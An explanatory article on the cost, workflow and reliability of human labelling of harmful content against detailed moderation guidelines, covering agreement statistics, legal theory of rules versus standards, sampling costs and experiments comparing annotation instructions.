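# The cost and labour of labelling harmful content under detailed moderation policies

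## How harmful content is labelled against a written policy

Labelling harmful content means sorting posts, images, videos and the outputs of AI models into categories such as hate speech, sexual exploitation or incitement to violence, according to a written policy. Users of large platforms upload far more material than any staff could review, so companies rely on software for much of the screening. Developers usually train this software on examples that people have labelled, and they need further labelled examples to measure how often it goes wrong. Labelling takes time and money, and it exposes labellers to distressing material. Labellers also disagree about what the policy requires.

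### What the labels are for, and who makes them

A safety dataset is a collection of texts, images, videos or model outputs that people have labelled for harm. One use is to train a classifier, a program that assigns new items to categories. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the streaming company Spotify, describes the usual process, in which experts write guidelines, annotators label content by them, and the classifier adjusts its internal weights until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Because the classifier is trained on the labels and not on the policy itself, it can learn the labels' mistakes. With a large language model, a company can instead put the policy text directly into the model's instructions and skip the training data. Palla and colleagues point out, however, that checking whether the model applies the policy as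 intended often still means comparing its decisions with labels from people.

Developers also use safety datasets to test how well their models detect harm. For *ChineseHarm-Bench* (2025), three professional annotators labelled Chinese-language content for this purpose. A third use is estimating prevalence, the share of items that belong to a harm category. To do this, a platform has a sample of live content labelled and counts the violations. In *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), who work at TikTok, write that labelling there serves both to train models and to measure prevalence.

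An annotator labels items to build or check a dataset, while a content moderator decides whether live posts break a platform's policy, a decision that affects the person who posted. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research that treats moderation as a specialised form of annotation done in near real time. On this view, moderation is also more demanding, because live situations often aren't covered by the platform's guidelines. Five of the paper's authors belong to the African Content Moderators Union. Two of them moderated Facebook posts through the outsourcing firm Sama, and another worked for Sama as a data labeller and quality analyst. In practice the two jobs overlap. Platforms reuse moderators' decisions as training data, and technology companies hire for both jobs through outsourcing firms, contractors that employ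 annotators or moderators on their behalf. According to *The People Behind the Screens*, a trade union report by UNI Global Union, moderators also train AI systems and review their errors.

### From policy to label

For *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They divide annotation into four stages: designing the task, managing annotators and collecting their labels, assessing quality, and either improving the labels or settling on a definitive set. Teams often repeat these stages several times before releasing anything.

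Designing a labelling task starts with a policy, but the policies that platforms publish for their users are a poor basis for labelling. In *Community Guidelines Make this the Best Party on the Internet*, Schaffner, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024) collected the policies of the 43 largest platforms that host users' content. They found that the policies were scattered across many pages, were often imprecise, and rarely defined what the platforms intended to moderate. Companies therefore write a second, internal policy. In *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) explain that Pinterest staff translate the broad public principles into detailed enforcement policies.

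Annotators work from a guideline, the written instructions that turn a policy into labelling decisions. They choose labels from a taxonomy, the list of harm categories and sub-categories. A taxonomy can be as small as "hateful" and "not hateful", but Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, argues that this misses much of what makes speech hateful, and points to a scheme with six main categories. Three cover abuse, divided by whether the target is an identity, an affiliation or a single person. The other three are neutral content, slurs used without hate, and counter speech (replies that oppose abuse). Each distinction needs its own definition and examples, which makes the guideline longer. Harvey and colleagues list the tension between a complete guideline and a readable one among the decisions that shape label quality. Annotators may also test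 a draft guideline before it is used. Palla and colleagues describe them inventing hypothetical posts and edge cases to find where the draft gives no clear answer.

Training comes next, usually through a pilot. Several annotators label the same items, the team measures how often they agree, and the guideline's writers revise the passages that caused problems. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes a test for annotators who join later. They label a small set of documents for which the team already has trusted answers, and if they match too few, the team retrains them or, preferably, repairs the guideline. Organisers sometimes state limits on what a pilot is meant to achieve. The calibration phase for *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of how models apply moderation rules to images with text, aimed to give annotators shared criteria, including criteria for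 when a case is undecidable. The researchers did not push annotators to agree on inherently ambiguous cases. They also left the calibration items out of their agreement figures, since people who have just discussed an item will naturally agree about it.

Annotators in the main round label independently. Each extra annotator adds to the cost, so teams limit how many label each item. TikTok gives clear-cut issues to one annotator and difficult ones to two, with a third to break ties. When two annotators label every item and a third breaks ties, 1,000 items take 2,000 judgements if the pair always agree and 2,150 if they disagree on 15% of items.

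Adjudication settles a disagreement between annotators by a further vote, a discussion or an expert's ruling. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), a benchmark built from posts on the social network Bluesky, two annotators disagreed about 31 posts in a random sample. They settled 21 by discussion, and a third annotator decided the other ten. Discussion is slower than a vote, but here it also led the annotators to improve the guideline for later posts.

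Auditors then check the finished labels. Some re-label a random sample, while others compare annotators' labels with a golden set, a small collection that policy experts have labelled and that is treated as correct. *Case as Judge* (2026) presents a system that decides new posts by comparing them with a library of past cases. Human moderators label the first cases in batches, and a batch enters the library only if agreement exceeds 95%. Otherwise, they revise the labels and review them again.

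After a guideline is revised, the existing labels still follow the old text. Palla and colleagues say that relabelling existing data is often impractical. One option that takes less work is to relabel selectively. The moderators in *Case as Judge* use keyword search and a search for similar content to find the cases that a policy change might affect, and correct only those. Pinterest ties every label to a fixed version of the policy. After a change, experts relabel the golden set so that the company can see which items changed category.

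### One borderline post

The following invented post would be hard for an annotator to label: "My landlord calls the refugees on our street rats and wants them run out of town. After last night I'm starting to see his point." The annotator has a guideline in three parts. The first part defines a post as hate speech if it is abusive and if it targets a protected group, or members of that group for belonging to it. This definition comes from an experiment by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. The other two parts are invented. The second exempts posts that quote hate speech to report or condemn it. The third sets severity levels: one for insults, two for comparisons with animals or disease, and three for calls to expel or attack people.

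"Rats" is plainly abusive. The short definition doesn't include a list of protected groups, so we will assume that the full guideline has one and that it includes refugees. It is harder to decide whether the exception for reported speech applies. The landlord's words alone would be exempt because the writer is reporting what somebody else said. The second sentence seems to lose the post that exemption, though "starting to see his point" is weaker than agreement, and nobody can tell from the post what happened last night. If the annotator decides that the writer does endorse the landlord, the severity depends on whether the writer endorses the comparison with rats, which is level two, or the wish to run people out of town, which is level three.

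Whether something is hate speech therefore has five possible answers rather than two: not hate speech, exempt, or one of three levels. Two conscientious people could read the same guideline and label the same content differently, one choosing "exempt" and the other "level three". Adding a clause that counts partial endorsement of a quotation as endorsement would require a definition of partial endorsement, with examples, and would give later annotators more to read and remember.

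Not every disagreement calls for a new clause. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of labelling problems, four of which could arise over this post. An annotator who forgot the exception has made an error. If the guideline doesn't cover partial endorsement, the instructions are ambiguous. The unexplained "last night" is a case of what they call impossibility, because the data do not contain enough information and rewriting the guideline cannot supply it. An annotator who relies on a private sense of how menacing the post sounds has introduced subjectivity. The fifth source is identity, where the wrong kind of annotator did the work, as when an AI system fills in a survey of human preferences. The distinction matters for workers' pay as well as for the data. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated all low-agreement labels as annotators' errors and refused to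 pay for them, although widespread disagreement more probably came from unclear instructions or undecidable items.

Real guidelines are far longer than the invented one. In 2021 a whistleblower leaked the 300-page guidelines that Facebook's moderators used. Chen and colleagues write that a TikTok guideline often has dozens of items and tens of thousands of words, and that the one for borderline sexual content has 17 sub-categories. One item under "adult body exposure" uses 26 words to define light cleavage exposure by the visibility of an "inverted V" between or below the breasts. The company's labelling model did badly on this item, so the engineers prepared an expanded definition of nearly 1,000 words for the model to consult in doubtful cases.

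### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

Labelling against a written policy assumes that there is one right answer and that the policy determines it. Röttger and colleagues call this prescriptive annotation: all annotators must apply the same stated belief, whatever they personally think of it. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, so the dataset works like a detailed opinion survey. For descriptive annotation, Röttger and colleagues asked annotators, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" For prescriptive annotation, they asked, "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and linked to the criteria.

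Whether prescriptive or descriptive labels are better depends on their purpose. A company enforcing its own policy needs prescriptive labels, which follow the written rules, because a model trained on a mixture of personal views will not apply the policy consistently. A researcher who wants to know whether younger and older people see the same comments as toxic needs descriptive labels, which record annotators' own views. Merging those labels by majority vote would erase the differences under study.

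The choice between a prescriptive and a descriptive scheme also affects how to interpret disagreement. When two annotators differ under a prescriptive scheme, either one of them misapplied the guideline or the guideline was inadequate, and someone has to fix the problem. Under a descriptive scheme, the difference may be the variation in opinion that the survey was meant to capture, or it may be a slip, and researchers can't tell which from the labels alone. Agreement scores then give some indication of how subjective the task is, but little of how well the annotators did it.

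Röttger and colleagues concede two criticisms of prescriptive annotation. Someone has to choose the belief that the guideline encodes, and may leave out the people whom the abuse targets. No guideline, however long, covers every case, so annotators still use some personal judgement. In its favour, they argue that outsiders can read and challenge a belief that is written down. Their main criticism is of datasets that fall between this approach and one that relies on annotators' own opinions. One early hate speech dataset, for example, gave its annotators 11 fine-grained criteria, which looks prescriptive, but one criterion was whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag, which annotators had to decide for themselves.

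### Measuring agreement

Inter-annotator agreement is the degree to which people working independently give the same item the same label. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which they match. This measure is weak because people can match by chance, and they will do so nearly all the time when harmful items are rare.

Two annotators might each review 1,000 posts and flag 20 as harmful, with ten posts flagged by both.

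| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A does not flag | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Labellers A and B agree on 980 of 1,000 posts (10 that both flagged and 970 that neither did), so their raw agreement is 98%. But B would also have matched A on 980 posts by flagging nothing.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

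kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which the two annotators would match if each flagged 2% of posts at random. Both would flag the same post with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and both would pass it with probability 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604, for a total of 0.9608. Their observed agreement is 0.98, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49. This means they achieved roughly half of the possible agreement beyond chance. If one annotator had instead given every post the same label without reading it, kappa would be exactly 0.

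If each had instead flagged half of the posts and they still matched on 98%, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be (0.98 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.96. Raw agreement is the same in both cases, and kappa differs greatly only because the proportion of posts flagged has changed.

The effect is just as strong in real data. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, used the records of two veterinary examiners who had judged whether 60 dogs were fit for breeding based on their left eyes. The examiners agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but "unfit" verdicts were rare and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers changed the agreed verdicts so that "fit" and "unfit" were about equally common, but kept the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

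Specialists describe the effect in two ways. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) treats it mainly as a fault in kappa, which skewed labels can lower even when the judges mostly agree, and reports raw agreement as well. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) attributes it more to raw agreement, which counts every shared "no" as a success even when the task is to spot the occasional "yes". The second description usually fits moderation better, since the purpose is to find the rare harmful post. A third figure, positive agreement, measures agreement on flagged posts directly. It is twice the number of shared flags divided by all the flags the two people raised, which for A and B is 20 / 40, or 50%. Negative agreement, the same calculation for the posts they passed, is 99%.

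Kappas from different datasets are hard to compare because kappa depends on prevalence, which varies with how each dataset was collected. TikTok tested its models on sexually suggestive content using 737 violating videos and 778 others, and a random sample of uploads would be unlikely to be so balanced. The same annotators using the same guideline would tend to score a higher kappa on that set than on a random sample.

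Two relatives of Cohen's kappa are common in this field, and *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) gives the formulas for both. Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's to more than two annotators, provided that every item receives the same number of labels, by taking the share of matching pairs on each item and averaging across items. Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement and is calculated as 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). This lets it handle missing labels and count a near miss, such as severity two against severity three, as less serious than a wide one. On all three measures, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value is agreement below chance. Many authors describe the scores using a 1977 scale, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". James notes that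 these thresholds are not universally accepted, and they make no allowance for prevalence.

A high agreement score also does not guarantee that the labels are right, because annotators can all misread a clause in the same way. Pinterest therefore calculates kappa between labellers and separately compares their labels with the golden set. Tian and colleagues treat a low kappa as a sign that the policy is ambiguous or the training has failed, and it prompts a review. When labellers agree with one another but not with the experts, the more likely cause is a shared misunderstanding of the policy, and the remedy is to retrain everyone on the part they misread.

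## What theory predicts about detailed guidelines, cost and agreement

A guideline tends to get longer and more specific each time a team clarifies an ambiguous passage. Legal scholars have studied for decades when such precision is worth its cost in legislation, and much of their reasoning also applies to labelling.

### Rules and standards

A rule names the facts that decide a case, while a standard states an aim and leaves the judgement to the person applying it. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) illustrates the difference with speed limits. Under a limit of 65 miles per hour, only the driver's speed matters, but if the law requires a reasonable speed, a court also has to consider the weather, the traffic and anything else relevant. In a hate speech guideline, "flag posts that compare a protected group to animals" is a rule, and "flag posts that degrade a protected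 group" is close to a standard.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when they are given content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, whereas courts give a standard its content afterwards. Korobkin explains that the author of a rule must think through a range of situations in advance, but anyone who later applies it need only check whether the relevant facts are present. A standard takes less work to write, but every adjudicator must establish the facts and also work out what follows from them, even if colleagues have already done so for identical facts. Rules are cheaper when similar cases come up often, because the rule only has to be written once, while standards are cheaper when cases are rare or differ a great deal.

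Large platforms handle enormous numbers of cases, which favours rules. How alike the cases are depends on the type of content. A guideline's author can list most of the ways nudity varies, but ironic or quoted abuse is much harder to define. Facebook has used both rules and standards, according to *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2024). Its public Community Standards contain phrases that need interpretation, such as "glorifying violence", while its unpublished Implementation Standards give moderators explicit directions for handling graphic images.

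Rules also tend to be underinclusive or overinclusive. Korobkin imagines a ban on night-time noise above 100 decibels, which is underinclusive because a reveller can legally play a stereo at 99 decibels beside a neighbour's bed. A rule that makes manufacturers fit a safety device even where it does nothing is overinclusive. A list of banned slurs would have both faults, because it would miss abuse in newly coined terms and catch people using a slur their own group has reclaimed.

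A standard can avoid both errors, but only if the people applying it judge well. Korobkin concludes that standards do better when those involved are perceptive and share an understanding of the vague terms and the values behind them. An outsourcing firm that recruits annotators in one country to judge posts from another can't count on that. Mistakes are also easier to spot and correct under a rule, which matters to a company that audits its annotators.

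Besides the costs of deciding and of making mistakes, the legal literature includes the cost of people's uncertainty about whether their conduct is lawful. This matters less in labelling because the people who post content rarely see the internal guideline. Annotators do face some uncertainty if their pay or ratings depend on matching an answer they can't predict.

Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, expect technology to make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. They foresee "micro-directives", machine-generated instructions as clear as a rule and as well suited to the situation as a standard. A classifier that gives a verdict on each post is a rough equivalent. But people still have to decide the right verdict for enough posts to train or test the classifier, so part of the cost moves into labelling.

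### How the two forms converge

Schauer (2005), in *The Tyranny of Choice and the Rulification of Standards*, observed that people who apply standards often turn them into rules, for instance by inventing three- or four-part tests. They also soften precise rules, so the two become more alike in practice. Coenen (2014), in *Rules Against Rulification*, illustrates how a standard becomes a rule with a theme park that admits anyone "mature enough to ride". If the park turns away a twelve-year-old, later admits a similar thirteen-year-old, and treats both decisions as binding, it has begun to create an unwritten age limit. Coenen argues that turning a rule into a standard meets more resistance. Deciding cases under a vague standard fills in what its author left open, whereas admitting a rider of four feet eleven under a five-foot minimum contradicts the rule.

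Laux and colleagues suggest that something similar happens to annotators. A person who has to flag depictions of violence may settle on flagging every image of a bleeding human, which makes later decisions quick. But courts converge because their published decisions bind later judges, whereas annotators who label independently don't see one another's decisions. One might flag blood and another visible weapons, so each would be consistent from image to image but they would keep disagreeing. Annotators under a standard should therefore become more consistent with themselves over time, but more consistent with one another only if the team pools its hard cases. Once the team writes those cases into the guideline, it has a set of rules and has only postponed the expense of writing them.

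A shortcut can defeat the purpose of a policy. Coenen discusses *Florida v. Harris* (2013), in which the US Supreme Court rejected a checklist that Florida's highest court had imposed for deciding whether police could rely on a drug-sniffing dog, because it wanted judges to weigh all the circumstances. A guideline's author could likewise forbid annotators to decide by keyword alone. Coenen acknowledges the worry that such prohibitions are futile in the long run, because every decided case makes the standard a little more specific.

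### Four kinds of complexity

People call a guideline complex when its criteria are very specific, it has many categories, its text is long, or it is often revised. These features often occur together, but they should have different effects. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) draws a related distinction for laws, between how finely a law separates kinds of behaviour and when it acquires that detail. A list of banned words can be short and highly specific. A page of instructions to weigh the speaker, the target, the setting and the likely effect is longer, but on Korobkin's account it is closer to a standard because it doesn't fix the weight of each factor.

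The table gives the effects one would expect from each change if the other three features stayed the same.

| Change | Agreement | Time per item | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| More specific criteria | Higher on cases that the criteria cover | Lower if they replace deliberation, higher if they add checks | Higher |
| More categories | Lower raw agreement; kappa can go either way | Higher | Higher |
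| Longer text | Higher while the additions clarify, then flat or lower | Higher when annotators look things up | Higher |
| More frequent revision | Lower just after a change, higher later if it removed an ambiguity | Higher until the new text is familiar | Recurs with every revision |

More specific criteria should raise agreement by leaving annotators less to guess. In *Hate Speech Criteria*, Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022) propose five matters that anyone defining hate speech should consider: which groups the definition protects, whether it covers socially dominant groups, whether the speaker's identity counts, what kind of negative reference to the group it requires, and which consequences matter. They illustrate the fourth with the message "They should lock you up!", which is threatening but which they would not count as hate speech unless something, such as a slur, connected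 the threat to the target's group. Annotators without that criterion could easily disagree about the message. Khurana and colleagues think a clear definition can confine disagreement to borderline cases but can't eliminate it, since even courts struggle to interpret hate speech laws consistently. Exceptions can also undo some of the gain because, according to Korobkin, the more exceptions a rule has, the more likely people are to apply it unpredictably.

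The effect on time is less certain. Legal scholars generally expect rules to speed up decisions because whoever wrote the rule has already done the hard thinking. Laux and colleagues doubt that this holds for labelling, where a decision often takes seconds and each extra condition is another thing to check. They expect the difference in time to narrow with practice. In their experiment, rules improved accuracy.

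Splitting a category can lower raw agreement on a given set of judgements but cannot raise it, because two people who choose the same sub-category have also chosen the same category. Kappa can still rise, because chance agreement falls. Suppose a taxonomy has two equally common labels and two annotators agree on 80% of posts. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.60. The team then splits each label in two, giving four equally common labels, and agreement falls to 75%. Chance agreement is now 25%, so kappa rises to 0.67. A team that reported only kappa would seem to have improved its labels, even though its annotators disagreed more often.

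A longer guideline helps only if the added text settles questions that a shorter one would leave open. Röttger and colleagues point out that annotators need to refer back to the guideline as they work, so a long one requires more training, more time per item and a well-designed interface. Annotators who don't get that time will work from memory. If only some of them remember a clause, the clause creates disagreements that would not have arisen without it.

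Rules work worst when they need frequent revision. Korobkin gives the example of a safety device that becomes cheap enough to be worth fitting. A rule that excuses manufacturers from fitting it is then out of date, while a standard that requires all cost-justified precautions needs no amendment. New slang can make a moderation rule outdated in the same way. After a revision, some annotators will keep applying the old text for a while.

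### A formula for the cost of a label

These effects fit into a simple formula:

cost per item = (writing + training + retraining at each revision) / number of items + wage × time per review × reviews per item + checking

The cost of writing the guidelines includes the experts' time, and the cost of checking includes audits and the golden set. If two reviewers label each item and a third breaks ties, the average number of reviews per item is 2 plus the disagreement rate. A 60-second review at $15 an hour costs $0.25, so with 30% disagreement, each item needs an average of 2.3 reviews and costs about $0.58 to review.

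The fixed cost per item depends much more on scale. Suppose a project spends $30,000 on writing a guideline and another $12,000 on giving 50 annotators 16 hours of training at the same wage. Twelve revisions, each with two hours of retraining for everyone, add $18,000, which brings the total to $60,000. That is $6 an item if the project labels 10,000 items, about ten times the cost of the reviews, but six cents an item if it labels a million. As the legal theory predicts, a guideline that would be extravagant for a small research dataset can be a minor expense for a platform.

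Disagreement has little effect on the cost of reviewing. Eliminating it completely would reduce the number of reviews per item from 2.3 to 2, a saving of 13%. A more detailed guideline that cut disagreement from 30% to 10% would save five cents an item, but the saving would disappear if annotators needed about six seconds longer for each review. A company that looked only at its reviewing costs would therefore have little reason to pay for a clearer guideline. The stronger argument for one is that wrong labels lead the platform to remove legitimate posts, miss abuse and train classifiers that repeat both mistakes. The formula leaves out this harm, as well as the effect of the material on annotators.

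Two of its assumptions make labelling look cheaper than it often is. The first is that a third reviewer always breaks the tie. This is true with only two labels, but with more, three reviewers can each choose a different one, and the item has to go to an expert. The second is that labels stay valid. If a policy change forced the invented project to redo a fifth of its million labels, the reviews alone would cost $115,000, nearly twice what the project spent on writing and training.

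### The price of rare content

The cost per item can be misleading when most items are harmless. Suppose that 0.29% of posts are hateful, the rate in one published dataset. A random sample would then contain, on average, one hateful post in about 345. With three labels per post, finding each hateful one takes roughly 1,035 judgements. At 100 judgements an hour and $20 an hour, that costs about $207, so a set of 1,000 hateful posts costs about $207,000. To have a 95% chance of finding even one hateful post, a team would need to look at about 1,030 posts.

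Teams can save some of this by requesting a third label only when the first two differ. If annotators disagree on 2% of posts, the cost per hateful post falls to about $139. Targeted sampling saves far more. The team selects posts that are likely to be hateful, such as those that contain certain keywords, that users reported, or that an existing classifier scored highly. If 20% of the selected posts are hateful, finding one takes five posts and 15 judgements, and costs $3.

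But the resulting dataset is a biased sample. Keyword searches find abuse the team already thought of, so coded or novel abuse will be scarce. A classifier trained on those posts may learn to treat the keywords themselves as abuse. Choosing posts by an older classifier's score has a similar drawback, because abuse that the older classifier misses will also be absent from the data used to train or test its successor.

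Targeted samples also make classifiers look more precise than they will be in use. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. In a test set where 20% of posts are hateful, 82% of the posts it flags are hateful. On live content with a prevalence of 0.29%, the figure is about 5%. The classifier's error rates are the same in both settings, but live content has far more harmless posts for each hateful one.

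A partial remedy is to sample posts that are likely and unlikely to be hateful at different, known rates, then weight each labelled post by how many it represents. Suppose a platform has a million posts, and a classifier scores 10,000 of them as risky. Annotators label 1,000 of the risky posts and find 200 hateful ones, which suggests 2,000 in the whole risky group. They also label 1,000 of the other 990,000 posts and find one, which represents 990 hateful posts. The estimated prevalence is 0.30%. If they had found none among the other posts, it would have been 0.20%, and if they had found two, 0.40%. Weighting corrects the bias in the estimate, but a precise figure still requires a large random sample of posts that look harmless.

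### Disagreement as error or as information

Some researchers think disagreement among labellers is valuable, though we have so far treated it as a problem. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, object that agreement scores and golden sets both assume a single correct answer. They note that people's reactions to hate speech vary with their ethnicity, their racial attitudes and how much they value free speech, variation that a majority vote discards.

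To investigate where such differences come from, Sang and Stanton worked with experts on hate speech to develop a questionnaire of 39 statements about a post, such as that it encourages violence or degrades people for who they are. The answers of 170 annotators reflected individual differences such as age and personality, and were related to the label each person finally chose. The annotators judged only one hateful post and one neutral one, so although the study supports the claim that disagreement has patterns, it can't show how often those patterns would change the labels in a large dataset.

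Defenders of agreement between annotators build on Röttger and colleagues' argument that a company enforcing a policy should use prescriptive labels. Khurana and colleagues apply this argument to most of the hate speech datasets they examined, because those datasets were built to train classifiers. They see a use for disagreement in other projects, such as a system that estimates how many people would find a post hateful.

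An invented example helps to test both positions. A phrase refers to a particular group, and 90% of that group find it abusive, compared with 10% of everyone else. The group makes up a fifth of a large pool of annotators, so 26% of the pool would flag the phrase. If three annotators chosen at random give their own opinions and the majority decides, they will flag it about 17% of the time. That figure would be 97% if all three came from the targeted group and 3% if none did.

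The critics are right that the usual outcome, "not abusive", hides a sharp and meaningful division. A prescriptive guideline could hide it too. If the guideline's author had never heard the phrase used as an insult and classed it as harmless, well-trained annotators from both groups would all label it harmless, in perfect agreement. But the example also supports the defenders. Without a shared rule, the platform would keep some posts up and remove other identical ones, depending on which three people reviewed them.

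Using the two kinds of annotation at different stages would resolve much of the dispute. A platform could survey people's own views before it writes the policy, paying attention to the groups that the abuse targets, and then train annotators to apply the policy. Training them to agree doesn't have to change what they believe, since someone can think a post is hateful and still report that it meets none of the criteria. The platform loses information only if it never asks for their opinions separately, and asking takes more time per item.

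Annotators still fall back on their own views where the guideline has gaps, so one objection to the defenders applies even under this division of labour. Because of these gaps, Röttger and colleagues recommend a diverse group of annotators even for prescriptive work. Professional experience doesn't close the gaps either. Sang and Stanton cite research in which two expert moderators reached a kappa of only 0.46. A team can always get agreement on an undecidable post by adopting a convention, such as "when in doubt, leave it up". That treats users consistently, but the resulting label isn't evidence that the post is harmless.

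Even where a policy settles the answer, agreement is a poor substitute for accuracy. When two annotators give different labels, at least one is wrong, so if they disagree on 30% of items, their average accuracy can't exceed 85%. But high agreement doesn't guarantee high accuracy. Suppose two annotators label yes-or-no items and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 82% of items if each is right 90% of the time, and also if each has the policy backwards and is right only 10% of the time.

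Annotators are more likely to share a mistaken shortcut than to read a policy backwards. Suppose their guideline prohibits comparing people to animals, and they start flagging every post that contains the word "rats". If 40 of 100 such posts are about pest control, the annotators will agree on all 100 and be wrong about 40. A golden set would expose this mistake if it included some posts about pests. It would not expose a badly drawn rule if the experts had labelled the set by applying that rule. In Korobkin's example, everyone can likewise agree that the rule permits a stereo at 99 decibels, even though it keeps the neighbour awake.

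## Experiments that vary the instructions

The most direct way to test these predictions is to have groups of people label the same items under different instructions. If researchers assign the instructions at random, a large difference in the labels probably comes from the instructions rather than the people. Only some of the experiments below used random assignment, and several are about building entrances, surgical instruments or advertising rather than harmful content.

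### Detailed criteria and short definitions

Röttger and colleagues tested their distinction between prescriptive and descriptive annotation on 60 people in the UK, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They randomly assigned the annotators to three groups, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, in the same order, for at least £16 an hour. One group gave personal opinions, and another applied a detailed guideline, which they opened through a link. The control group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, but saw only the short definition quoted earlier, which covers posts that are abusive and target a protected group.

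| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Kappa depends on how common each label is, but the groups differed too little in this to explain the gap. Judging by the scores, the less common label made up about 17% of answers in the detailed-guideline group and about 20% in the other two, so chance agreement was similar in all three.

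The short definition did no better than asking for opinions. People who saw it disagreed about much the same posts as people who were asked for their own views, which suggests that they were giving their own views too. "Abusive" is close to a standard, so 20 strangers will not all apply it to the same posts.

A fall in disagreement of this size saves about five cents an item under the cost formula given earlier. Röttger and colleagues give no timings, so we can't tell from their experiment whether slower reviews would cancel the saving.

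The choice of posts probably made the effect look larger than it would be in ordinary labelling. Röttger and colleagues took all 200 posts from an older dataset, using only those on which its three annotators had split two to one. In a random sample, most posts would be plainly harmless and people would agree about them under any instructions, so a guideline would have less room to improve agreement.

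It is also unclear which feature of the guideline helped. The guideline was longer and more specific than the short definition, and in the prompts printed in the paper, only the detailed-guideline group was asked to disregard their own feelings. The researchers also did not compare the labels with a golden set, so some of the 94% agreement could be agreement on the same mistakes.

An earlier experiment also found little benefit from a short definition. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, showed 20 German tweets about the refugee crisis to 56 internet users. They randomly assigned 25 people to see Twitter's two-sentence definition of hateful conduct at the start of the survey and again above every tweet, and the other 31 to see no definition. Both groups said whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it and how offensive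 it was. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 for every question in both groups, and it was not consistently higher among those who saw the definition.

People who saw the definition wanted to ban 33% of the tweets on average, compared with 18% in the group that did not see it. They also gave the same answer to the hate speech question and the ban question in 482 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues conclude that these people had partly aligned their own opinions with the definition. A short definition can therefore change people's judgements without making them agree more.

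One likely reason is that the definition lists ethnicity, national origin and religious affiliation among the protected characteristics but does not mention refugees, so readers repeatedly had to decide whether an attack on refugees was an attack based on one of those characteristics. Familiarity with the subject did not help much either. Before the experiment, six of the researchers, who knew the published definitions well, labelled a larger set of tweets in pairs and reached an alpha of only 0.38. However, the experiment used only 20 tweets and 56 people, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement.

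### The time that criteria take

Hou (2024), in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, recorded working hours as well as agreement. Two people labelled 400 tweets as toxic or not toxic without criteria, and two others labelled the same tweets with detailed criteria. Under the criteria, a tweet is toxic only if it is both aggressive and aimed at other people. Annotators scored aggression by adding one point for each type of aggressive expression, such as an insulting noun, and half a point for each type of intensifier, such as a rhetorical question, an order or irony. A tweet full of swear words aimed at nobody is therefore not toxic. Hou designed the criteria partly to protect speakers of African American English, whose ordinary usage was often labelled as offensive in earlier datasets.

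Raw agreement was 76.5% and kappa was 0.52 without the criteria, compared with 92.5% and 0.75 with them. The annotators without criteria reported 4 and 4.5 hours of work, and those with criteria reported 7 and 8 hours, after five hours of training each. If the reported work hours covered only the 400 tweets, each judgement took about 38 seconds without criteria and 68 seconds with them. But the hours are the annotators' own estimates for all the work they were given, which may have included other material.

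Taken at face value, these figures support the cost formula. If a third person settled every disagreement at the same speed as the first two, the criteria would save about four seconds of tie-breaking per tweet but add almost a minute in total to the two main reviews. At $15 an hour, the ten hours of training would also add 38 cents to each of the 400 tweets.

The comparison of agreement is weaker than it looks, because Hou did not assign people at random and each kappa comes from a single pair. The two annotators given criteria were both graduate students of linguistics. The other two were a marketing student and a linguistics student, whom Hou chose to resemble the mixed backgrounds of crowd workers. The pair of linguists might well have agreed more often than the mixed pair even without criteria. One of the annotators given criteria also mentioned a group discussion, which may have brought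 that pair's labels closer together.

The criteria also changed which tweets counted as toxic. Hou found a kappa of 0.29 to 0.40 between annotators who had used the criteria and annotators who had not, lower than within either pair. The criteria had replaced the ordinary idea of an offensive tweet with a narrower one. Someone who thinks a slur does harm even when it is not aimed at anyone would find the more consistent labels less accurate.

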